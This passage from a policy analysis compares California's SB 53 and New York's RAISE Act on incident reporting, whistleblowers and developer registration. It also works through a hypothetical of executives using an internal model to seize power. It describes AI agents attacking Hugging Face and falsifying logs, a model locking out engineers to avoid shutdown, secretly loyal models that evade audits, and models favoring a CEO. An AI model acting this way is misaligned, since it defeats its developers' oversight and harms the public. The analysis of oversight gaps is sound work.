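By Bonta's account, his subpoenas have produced little so far. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can meet with investigators regularly and still give them very little information. A judge may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over. The company can object that a request is too broad or asks for privileged legal advice. It can also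 ask the court to keep trade secrets out of the public record, so Bonta's office could learn a good deal that the public doesn't.

His office also needs people who can understand the material. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that the office is strengthening its in-house expertise through an AI oversight program. The METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI access to examine the agents' logs, so lawyers who obtained the same logs would need a similar budget or a much narrower question.

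Other governments have asked OpenAI for information. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the breach, according to its Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, served formal demands for documents on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of OpenAI.

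### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta has an agreement with OpenAI that he does not have with its competitors. Signed in October 2025, it set conditions for the company's corporate restructuring and left the nonprofit foundation in control of the new for-profit company. According to Shopifreaks, it also included binding security commitments, including one to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

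It is easy to overestimate how much information the agreement gives the state. Shopifreaks and *OpenAI Report Card* describe terms about how OpenAI governs itself, but neither mentions a right for the Attorney General to receive test results or a list of incidents. The Standard reports that state authorities told OpenAI that California has an "ongoing interest" in its safety efforts, but that interest does not require OpenAI to file anything.

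The agreement is more useful for identifying where records should exist. If a committee reviews every model, there should be records of what OpenAI told it about the research model and what it decided. Investigators can subpoena those records by name, a request that is harder to evade than one for everything about safety. If the committee never reviewed the research model, perhaps because OpenAI did not intend to release it, Bonta could ask whether the company had kept its promise.

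*OpenAI Report Card* doubts that the committee has the staff and resources the agreement requires. It also objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The review is openly hostile to OpenAI, but the overlap matters here because a director who wanted to warn the state about the company would usually be responsible for running it too.

The Attorney General also supervises charities, and California law lets him investigate whether a charity is serving its stated purpose. This gives him another basis for questioning the OpenAI Foundation. He could not use this authority with a developer that has no charity in its structure.

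### Which employees SB 53 protects

An employee can tell the state about a problem before it becomes public. SB 53 gives special protection to covered employees, defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests for dangerous capabilities would normally qualify. An engineer who makes training runs faster probably would not, even if they were the first to notice agents leaving messages for one another. It is less clear whether an ordinary security responder, like those who handled the June alert, would qualify, because the definition refers to critical safety incidents and most of a responder's work concerns other things.

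A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the company's own reports.

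The developer may not punish the employee for such a report or use a company policy or a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent one. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

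Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can raise these concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them. But these updates go to the employee and the company's leaders, so the state learns of a concern only if someone passes it on.

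From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report on what covered employees have told his office. It can include only anonymized and aggregated information, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. Because so few people at each company are eligible, the report could be little more than a count. Employees' individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and until the first yearly report appears, the public does not know whether any covered employee has reported to the office.

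### Contractors and everyone else

The San Francisco Public Press called SB 53's whistleblower protections an "illusion" in a headline. Critics object that the protections exclude most employees and all contractors. Defenders reply that California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency.

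The reply works when a company has broken a rule. SB 53 is a state statute, so a salesperson who discovers that the company lied in its transparency report can tell the Attorney General or Cal OES and rely on general whistleblower law. SB 53's special protection adds little in that case.

SB 53's whistleblower protection adds much more when the conduct is dangerous but legal. Suppose a company's framework says nothing about how closely staff must watch internal tests, and an engineer sees thousands of agents running over a weekend with nobody on duty. The engineer may not be able to point to any law the company has broken. A covered employee could still report the danger under SB 53 if it counted as a catastrophic risk. Other staff would have no clear protection under either law. SB 53 leaves so much to each company's framework that cases like this could be common.

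Self-employed contractors are worse off because section 1102.5 protects only employees. If a freelancer had noticed early on that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off in contractors' conversations and had told the state, they could have lost the work without a remedy under either provision. The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

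New York's bill, as introduced in 2025, also protected workers who raised safety concerns. The final law omits that provision, so employees there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

| | SB 53's special protection | California's general law | New York's general law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Covered employees | All employees | Current and former employees, and self-employed contractors |
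| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of law | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Where they may report it outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | Any public body, usually after trying to tell the employer |
| Anonymous process inside the company | Yes, at large frontier developers | Not required | Not required |

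New York's general law is in some ways broader than the protection California wrote specifically for AI workers, because it covers contractors and does not require a danger to threaten 50 people. The engineer who saw the unwatched agents would have a better case under New York's law than under California's. But New York has no process designed for these companies, no monthly updates and no yearly count of disclosures. Having to tell the employer first could also discourage someone who wants to stay anonymous, though the law waives this step in some cases, such as imminent and serious danger.

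### How early each route could have reached the July events

Bonta can use his subpoena to obtain records that OpenAI would not have included in a routine report. But he served it 79 days after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended, and he announced his investigation only after both companies had made the attack public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, his office might have had no reason to investigate.

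An employee could have acted much sooner. Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI had disagreed on 27 June with the advice to let the hacking test continue. If the employee had used the internal process, the company would have owed them an update within about a month, roughly two weeks after the attack ended. A call to the Attorney General could have brought the state in before the attack began. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was violating SB 53, or that a test that had so far broken into only an OpenAI service posed a catastrophic risk. Many careful people would have hesitated, especially since their colleagues had judged the same alert harmless.

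## New York's new office and its registration of developers

By 1 January 2027, every large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in New York must register with DIGIT and name its main owners. California has no such register, so Cal OES has to work out for itself which companies must send it a summary under SB 53. Seven months after that law took effect, a senior legislator still couldn't tell whether anyone was complying.

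### DIGIT's staff and money

Governor Hochul proposed DIGIT in January 2026 as the "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to the National Law Review. She wanted the office to handle frontier models and also to coordinate the state's approach to social media, chatbots, algorithmic pricing and AI-generated performers.

The RAISE Act's list of defined terms, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), refers to DIGIT only as an office within the Department of Financial Services that reports to the superintendent, the department's head. Kaitlin Asrow is currently the acting superintendent. DIGIT is therefore a small unit in a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers.

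On 21 September, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and Hochul expected more full-time staff to join in the following weeks and months. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), an account of her announcement by the local radio station WRFA, gives no headcount or budget, so it is hard to tell from outside how many people will be reading the filings in January.

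Large frontier developers will pay for the office. The department divides the cost of administering the Act among them in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't specify the basis for those shares. Suppose the work costs $6 million a year and six companies register. Equal shares would be $1 million each. If shares were based on revenue, a company with half of the group's revenue would owe $3 million. Either sum is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although DIGIT must review their incident reports too.

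### What a company discloses when it registers

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. The table lists what the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires in the disclosure statement.

| Field | What the company must give |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Its name and every name under which it does business |
| Addresses | Its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York |
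| Owners, if the company or its ultimate parent is privately held | Everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more now, and everyone who did in the previous five years |
| Owners, if the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded | Everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more |
| Contacts | A main contact, who receives questions from DIGIT and other government bodies, and two substitutes |

Officials would learn the most from the ownership fields when a developer is a private company. They could see, for instance, that a foreign state's investment fund held 8% of the developer, or that a large early backer sold its stake three years ago. The threshold for public companies is so high that many would have no owners to list. A developer that belongs to a listed company, as Google belongs to Alphabet, could name its parent. If a private developer sold shares on a stock exchange, its list might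 shrink from a dozen names to none. Officials could still learn about large stakes, because federal securities rules already require holders of more than 5% of a public company to disclose them.

Ownership is also a rough guide to control. The Act doesn't define beneficial ownership, and the statement has no field for voting rights, board seats or who inside the company can give orders about a model. An investor with 3% of the company and the right to appoint two directors might not appear in the statement.

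DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act excludes only the contact details, so DIGIT could arguably list the developers' owners too, but "a list of large frontier developers" could equally mean a list of only their names.

Even a bare list of names would help officials spot missing summaries. Suppose nine companies register, and by mid-April 2027 DIGIT has internal-use summaries from seven of them. An official can call the other two and ask whether they made no assessment or made one and didn't send it. Cal OES could ask this only of companies it already believed to be covered. Registering also makes it awkward for a company to argue later that it was never a large frontier developer.

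The list will be more informative about companies near the compute threshold, whose training compute isn't public, than about OpenAI and Anthropic, which everybody knows belong on it. A company that registers has in effect told the state that it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, so a developer that wrongly concludes that it doesn't will be missing from the list. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue will also be missing.

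The fields named in the statute don't cover how many models a company has, how much computing power it controls, which training runs are under way or which unreleased models its staff use. An official could read every statement and not learn that a company had begun training a model ten times larger than its last one. But DIGIT decides the form of the statement and can require other information. The state would probably learn more from the answer to one extra question, such as "Which frontier models have you trained or begun to train?", than from all the other fields together. The answer could go out of date, since a company renews its statement only every two years unless a model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially.

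A company that doesn't file faces a DIGIT penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The Attorney General could probably seek up to $1 million more. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lets her sue a large developer that fails to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement seems to be one.

### One incident on two clocks

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of one of its agents, which has disabled a clinic's computers, and that a patient has been hurt as a result. The developer immediately recognizes this as a critical safety incident. It must report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March and to California by Tuesday 16 March. If other patients are in imminent danger, both laws also require it to warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March.

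New York would hear about the incident up to 12 days before California, but its report would probably be less detailed. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, predicted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that companies may struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline because the first days after something goes wrong tend to be chaotic. On the Thursday, the company might know that the agent got out but not how. New York allows the company to amend the report once it learns more but doesn't require it to. A company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to wait another week and a half to send it to California, so the shorter deadline may speed up both.

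A 72-hour report could miss a lot, as the July intrusion shows. If New York's law had been in force and the intrusion had qualified, the report would have been due on 23 July, three days after OpenAI found the evidence in its agents' files. The investigators published their finding about falsified logs more than a month later.

The shorter deadline doesn't make any more events reportable, because New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

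### What DIGIT could add by rule

Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) gives an open-ended list of examples: information after a critical safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and copies of safety frameworks.

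The first report on an incident contains little information, but DIGIT could make a rule that requires more afterwards. It might require a second report after 30 days that explains how the company noticed the problem, whether there had been earlier warnings and when it plans to use the model again. A rule on frameworks could also be useful, because DIGIT could ask for their unredacted text.

DIGIT's power to require reports of near misses, such as a break-in that hurt nobody, is less clear. A rule can't change the statute's definition of an incident. DIGIT could present the requirement as additional reporting, but a company would probably object that legislators deliberately limited most reportable incidents to those that cause harm. A company might even argue that "may consider" lets DIGIT consider new requirements but not impose them. That reading is weak because DIGIT wouldn't need the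 statute's permission just to consider them.

The authority to set safety standards is even less clear. Alston & Bird described the department as setting safety standards for frontier models. The final section on rules mentions reporting and publication, so DIGIT would have a much weaker legal basis for telling a company how many weeks to test a model before release.

DIGIT doesn't appear to have issued any rules or guidance under the Act by early December 2026. New York normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so unless DIGIT uses an emergency procedure, developers will have only the statute to follow when they make their first filings. *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 3 December the department asked banks, financial technology firms and AI developers how they supervise AI agents that carry out tasks for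 consumers. The department could gather information for RAISE Act rules in the same way.

Some legislators already want more than rules can provide. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill at the end of October, which StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes. Developers would have to:

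- report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated;
- report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours;
- have state-licensed examiners evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.

DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would also cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including well-funded companies with few sales.

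DIGIT might be able to require the quarterly research reports under its existing authority. The reports would cover a subject that a company can arguably leave out of its internal-use summaries. The examiners and the limits on computing power would almost certainly need a new law.

### The yearly report

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must report every year, in anonymized and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must also recommend any changes to the Act and include anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could therefore use it to tell legislators how many internal-use summaries it had received and how useful they were, which California's report does not allow.

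The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires DIGIT to send its annual report to the governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members. WRFA calls the report public, and it would probably become public, but DIGIT has no express duty to publish it. Developers' anonymity may be hard to keep. If DIGIT's public list has eight names on it and the report describes one theft of model weights, readers will guess whose weights were stolen, and DIGIT may respond by saying very little. The report will also be slow, so legislators might first read about the clinic incident of March 2027 ten months later.

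### The Attorney General's unit

Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on 17 November. She has chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help the office's other investigators and draft policy proposals, according to EconoTimes.

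ASSET will have to divide its time between the RAISE Act and other work. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit will also handle digital scams, threats to privacy and, from June 2027, new protections for children who use chatbots. The public complains steadily about those subjects, while violations of the RAISE Act may be rare and hard to detect, so the unit could easily end up spending most of its time on scams.

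The Act lets James sue for penalties but, unlike the proposed second bill, doesn't provide for court orders to stop dangerous activity. She may be able to seek such orders under older state law, as Bonta is doing in California.

James has also created a whistleblower channel that the legislature left out. In September, her office publicized a portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reports. The portal doesn't itself protect the jobs of workers who use it.

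### Whether a financial regulator suits the job

The December 2025 text gave the Department of Financial Services no such role. Two lawyers discussed the change with the Cybersecurity Law Report while the amendment was still before the legislature. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine called the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country" and thought its involvement could make a big difference to enforcement. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expected a "supervisory mindset" like that of a banking regulator.

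The department does have relevant experience. Since 2017, its cybersecurity regulation has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it is used to handling hurried first reports, as well as confidential filings from reluctant companies. It also follows AI closely, and has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model may be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

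The comparison with banking has limits. A bank needs a license, and examiners can inspect its books. The RAISE Act's sections on reporting, registration and rules don't give DIGIT a similar right to examine a developer's records or test its models, and the registration section lists no grounds for rejecting a company. DIGIT will have a bank supervisor's outlook, but for now it will mostly have the power to handle filings. This fits Mohan's prediction. He expected vigorous enforcement of clear duties, such as filing the disclosure statement and paying the fee, but was unsure about vaguer questions, such as whether an incident is reportable.

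The office needs technical staff to answer those vaguer questions. Deciding whether a model's deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk requires understanding the model, the test and the company's monitoring. Gilman's compliance background is well suited to setting up a filing system but doesn't supply that knowledge. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the state needs independent experts as capable as the companies' own researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". He was arguing for the second bill's licensed examiners, but the same worry applies to whoever reads the summaries in 2027.

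New York has begun to bring in some outside expertise. Hochul launched a center for independent safety testing of frontier models on 10 November, the day the portal opened, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026). The center will draw on specialists from institutions across the state. A research center at Binghamton University could also help. SUNY, the state university system, describes it as a home for technical work on AI safety and security. Researchers at either center could test any model that is on sale, but the Act's reporting duties don't require a company to give them access to unreleased models.

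Companies and the federal government worry more about duplication. Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the country can't have 50 states regulating AI in 50 highly technical ways, and a White House official complained to Spangler about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". The general worry is reasonable, but these two laws are weak examples of the problem. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper thought a company that complied with SB 53 would be "most of the way there" in New York. The extra work is mainly a short registration form, a fee, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and getting DIGIT's approval for any unusual reporting schedule.

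That could change if DIGIT uses its rulemaking power. California doesn't ask the questions DIGIT might add to a summary or an incident report, so the rules most informative to officials would create the most extra work. They would also strengthen the argument for a single federal law. Newman thought it "almost guaranteed" that the federal government would challenge the RAISE Act in court, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to bring such cases against state AI laws.

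## A hypothetical seizure of power by company insiders: what each report would show

In the hypothetical case below, a few executives use an unreleased model to gain political and economic power they have no right to. This is a harder test for reporting laws because the people who run the company are the danger. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes insiders' misuse of powerful internal systems among the concerns about models that stay inside a company.

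### The invented case, month by month

The company is a privately held large frontier developer with offices in San Francisco and New York. In January 2027 it finishes training a model above the computing threshold, and it keeps the model in-house from February through October. Most employees use it for programming and research. From March, three executives also use copies of it to try to gain control of public offices and important markets by illegitimate means, and the model follows their instructions.

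The safety staff know nothing about the project. They honestly assess the model's risks every quarter, and the company sends both states a summary at the quarter's end.

| Month in 2027 | Inside the company | Cal OES receives | DIGIT receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Training ends | Nothing | The disclosure statement, due by 1 January |
| February | Staff begin to use the model | Nothing | Nothing |
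| March | The executives begin their project | A summary of the safety staff's assessment | The same summary |
| April | The project gets more computing power | Nothing | Nothing |
| May | A safety employee asks about the extra computing power and gets no answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| June | The project continues | A second summary | The same summary |
| July | One of the executives raises their stake in the company from 4% to 9% | Nothing | Probably a renewed disclosure statement that lists the executive as an owner |
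| August | The project continues | Nothing | Nothing |
| September | The project continues | A third summary | The same summary |
| October | The last month of purely internal use | Nothing | Nothing |
| November | The company releases the model and posts a transparency report on its website | Nothing | Nothing |

By the end of November, Cal OES has three documents and DIGIT has five. The summaries could be accurate as far as their writers know and still not mention the project. DIGIT's July update is the only filing related to the plot, and it shows an executive increasing their stake in their own company, which is not suspicious.

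The attorneys general receive no regular filings under either law. California's attorney general might hear from the safety employee in May, if that employee decides to go outside the company. The company must state the model's intended uses in its November transparency report, but neither law requires it to describe what it did with the model in the nine months before release.

Now suppose the safety staff discover the project in June and write an assessment of it. The company would have to summarize that assessment for the states only if it concerned catastrophic risk, so the requirement depends largely on whether the plan fits the legal definition of that term.

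### Whether the plan is a catastrophic risk

The definition requires a risk of serious physical or financial harm from a single incident, and many seizures of power would not cause such harm. Executives who used bribes and forged documents to gain control of a government agency might not injure anyone or destroy anything. A gradual takeover would also be hard to describe as one incident.

The harm must also come from one of the listed kinds of conduct, and an obedient model may not be engaged in any of them. A cyberattack or a serious crime counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here the executives are supervising it. Evading the control of its developer or user also counts, but the executives are the model's users and it does what they ask.

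Weapons are the clear exception, because the law attaches no condition about human oversight to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. Suppose the executives asked the model for expert help with a biological weapon so that they could threaten a government. Even with the model obeying them, the plan would count if it carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties.

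The argument about supervision gets weaker as the executives delegate more. Suppose they order several thousand agents to take $2 billion from a rival's accounts and don't look at the results until a week later. The agents have followed an order, but it is hard to say that anyone meaningfully supervised the theft. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), says that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and that people at the leading companies review less than 0.01% of what their internal agents do. Three executives could not follow much of the work of even 3,000 agents.

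A plan that relied on autonomous theft or hacking could therefore be a catastrophic risk even if the model followed its instructions throughout. Propaganda, bribery and election fraud are not on the list of crimes, so a plan that relied on those instead probably could not be, however many agents took part. The legislature did not draw this line to address illegitimate power, and it seems an odd one for that purpose.

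The exclusion for lawful federal activity wouldn't protect executives who helped officials seize power illegally, but in a real crisis the legality might be disputed. If officials claimed emergency powers and the company helped them, a court might take months to decide whether the claim was valid. Until then, the company would have to decide for itself whether it had a risk to report.

SB 53 also has an exception for conflicting federal contracts, so if a contract barred the company from disclosing how an agency used the model, Cal OES might not hear about that use. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) has no such exception.

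### If the insiders turn the model against their own company

In a harder version of the case, the board learns of the project on 10 August and orders engineers to shut the model down. The executives tell the model to keep running and lock the engineers out, and it does. Is the model now "evading the control of its frontier developer", even though it is still obeying its users?

The statutory phrase is "its frontier developer or user", so on a natural reading evading either one is enough. The developer is whoever trained the model, here the company. New York defines a "person" to include individuals and groups acting together as well as corporations, but the three executives did not train this model on their own behalf. A model that follows their orders to shut out the company's engineers therefore seems to be evading its developer.

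The executives' lawyers would answer that a company can act only through people, and that a chief executive's orders are normally the company's orders. On that view, the model has followed orders from one side in a dispute within its developer's management. This argument is fairly good until the board gives a contrary order or dismisses the executives, and much weaker after that. If the leader of the plot were a research director with no authority over the model's use, the company would have a strong case from the start.

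The harm requirement still applies, but it may be easier to meet in this version. Both laws define property to include intangible property, and neither specifies whose property must be lost. If the executives' model destroyed or took weights worth more than $1 billion, the company's own loss might count, though a fall in its share price would not.

If the lockout caused harm on that scale, it would be a critical safety incident, and the company would have to report it to both states. If a model fed false records to the safety staff, that might also qualify under the rule on deception, but only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. That again depends on whether the plan fits the definition of catastrophic risk.

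It is less clear whether a report is due before the board finds out. California's deadline runs from the day the developer "discovers" the incident, and for months only the people responsible know about it. A court could hold that the company knew what its chief executive knew. But courts sometimes decline to do so when an officer was acting against the company, and neither statute has a rule for this situation.

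### What the safety framework must cover

The laws come closest to the problem in the safety framework. Among the ten matters that the California Legislature requires a large developer to describe are three that bear on insiders:

- how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties";
- how its internal governance makes sure that staff carry out the framework;
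- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

The words "internal or external" rule out a framework that deals only with foreign spies and criminal hackers. A company also has to give some explanation of what stops its own staff from altering or copying a model.

Suppose the invented company's framework requires both the research and security teams to approve any change to a model's weights. If the executives have the model retrained with only their own approval, the company has broken its framework, whatever their purpose, and California could seek a penalty. An employee who noticed the missing approval could report a violation to the Attorney General without proving, or even suspecting, a plan to seize power.

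This is probably the most practical way for the laws to reach such a plan, because a missing signature is much easier to recognize than an illegitimate ambition. SB 53's whistleblower rules also slightly broaden who may report it. Under those rules, theft or alteration of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, whereas a company has to report it to Cal OES only after death or bodily injury. A security engineer whose job is to protect the weights therefore has a better claim to be a covered employee.

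However, the rule about weights does not apply to executives who only use the model, because giving it orders neither modifies nor transfers it. Limits on who may give which orders would have to come from the sections on governance and internal use, which a company can keep as brief as it likes. Those sections also need to cover only catastrophic risk, so a company could satisfy the law with a framework that never mentioned executives using a model for their own ends.

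### What information would reveal such a plan

The best-known work on this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) credits it with identifying hard-to-detect secret loyalties as a risk factor for a coup. Later writers have examined in more detail what outsiders would need to know.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. An obedient model, by contrast, follows whoever has the right to instruct it. The three executives in the hypothetical case don't need a secret loyalty as long as the model obeys them, but they might want one if they expected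 to lose their positions.

Ordinary models may already favor the person in charge. *Loyalty Capture*, a November 2026 study, tested eight frontier models in 5,757 trials, asking each for investment advice on behalf of a fictional company. It found that the models favored the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense, though nobody had trained them to do this. Giving biased investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, and the study measured the models' outputs, not their intentions. But the results suggest that a company can't assume a model will put the organization ahead of the boss.

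According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI's Grok 4 was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, behavior that xAI described as unintended. Outsiders could observe Grok 4's answers because it was a public product, but they can't observe the answers of a model that only employees use.

Charnock and colleagues provide the most useful list of questions to compare with the two laws, because they wrote it partly with the quarterly summaries in mind. The questions include who has access to internal models, how senior those people are, which uses the company prohibits, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to internal models. They argue that information about access helps outsiders judge insider risk and how concentrated control over powerful systems is.

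The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends monitoring the instructions people give to AI systems that do research inside the company, on the theory that an insider would use those systems to do the technical work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends testing whether a model favors particular named people, and controlling access to the training process, including executives' access. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the major decisions that only a human may make.

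| Information | Who asks for it | Closest match in the required documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can command the models, and with what limits | Charnock and colleagues | The framework's governance section, if the company chooses to include it; New York's list of owners |
| How computing power is allocated | Charnock and colleagues | None |
| What people instruct the models to do | *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* | None, and neither law requires companies to keep the logs |
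| Whether a model favors a particular person | *A research agenda for secret loyalties* | None directly; the framework must cover unauthorized changes to unreleased weights |
| Which decisions only humans may make | Pistillo and colleagues | The framework's governance section, if the company chooses to include it |

One of the three executives appears on New York's ownership list in July, but the other two could direct thousands of agents without owning any shares.

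Better summaries might not have exposed the hypothetical plot either. Charnock and colleagues suggest four disclosures for companies to prioritize, and neither access nor computing power is among them. Their measure of computing power is a company-wide total averaged over a month, so it would look normal even if the executives' project used 5% of it. An official would need the figures broken down by project, with a named person responsible for each project.

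Another problem is that companies write their own answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since their statements leave a written record that regulators can use later. That is reasonable for a company that expects to deal with the same regulators in five years, but much less reassuring when the people involved are trying to gain power over the government those regulators work for.

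Hidden loyalties are even harder to find from documents. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, testing models from the outside mostly missed the loyalties researchers had planted in them, while inspecting the training data found them reliably. These laws do not give either state's office a right to see training data.

### Whether a few people could do it

A skeptic would say that SB 53 and the RAISE Act shouldn't be judged by this case. Three executives can't take over a government on their own. They would need engineers to keep the servers running, people to move the money, and officials willing to follow unlawful orders, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. The plot would also leave a trail of computing bills, bank transfers and messages. Prosecutors can enforce laws against bribery, fraud and hacking without an internal-use summary, and those laws apply no matter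 what tool the offender uses.

The history of SB 53 supports the skeptic's view of its purpose. In the bill's findings, the legislature described catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. It did not mention company leaders seizing power. It would be unfair to call the law a failure for missing something it was never meant to catch.

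The claim that many people would have to cooperate is less secure, because agents are taking over work that used to need employees. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a general request while people supervised. People examined about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of agent activity that Anthropic's monitors flagged each week. Insiders may now be able to give an agent a strange task that they would once have had to give an engineer, who might have objected.

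Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with AI agents escaping human control, so applying their figures to a plot by executives is an inference. They also report that people still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but those people are mostly senior. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* similarly argues that executives and technical leaders have direct access to the training systems, can get around security and monitoring requirements, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

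The same essay is fairly optimistic about defense, at least compared with defense against models that develop bad goals on their own. A human plotter has to tell the AI what to do, in words that somebody else can read. There are few plausible beneficiaries, perhaps 25 high-priority people, or up to 2,000 counting every insider with access to the training systems. A company that catches a plotter can remove them. Different companies' models could also check one another's work, since the same person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them.

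Most of these advantages depend on the company. Someone has to keep the logs and read them, and executives must not be able to turn the logging off. The essay's author is not confident that companies are doing this now. Checking one company's model against another's helps little when the model is used only inside the company, and the author thinks it more likely than not that one company will get so far ahead that no comparable rival is left to check it.

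The skeptic is probably right that a plot on this scale would be difficult in 2027 and that somebody would notice something, but that person is unlikely to be an official at Cal OES or DIGIT. In the hypothetical, the safety employee is the first to see anything odd, in May. The clearest evidence is an April computing bill, which neither law requires the company to disclose.

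## Who may read the reports, and California's proposals for wider reporting

Suppose the safety staff in the hypothetical company had discovered the executives' project, and the company had sent Cal OES a summary that alarmed the official who read it. SB 53 probably wouldn't let Cal OES send that summary to the governor, a legislator or the FBI, although it lets Cal OES send them some other reports.

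### Where a report can go after it reaches Cal OES

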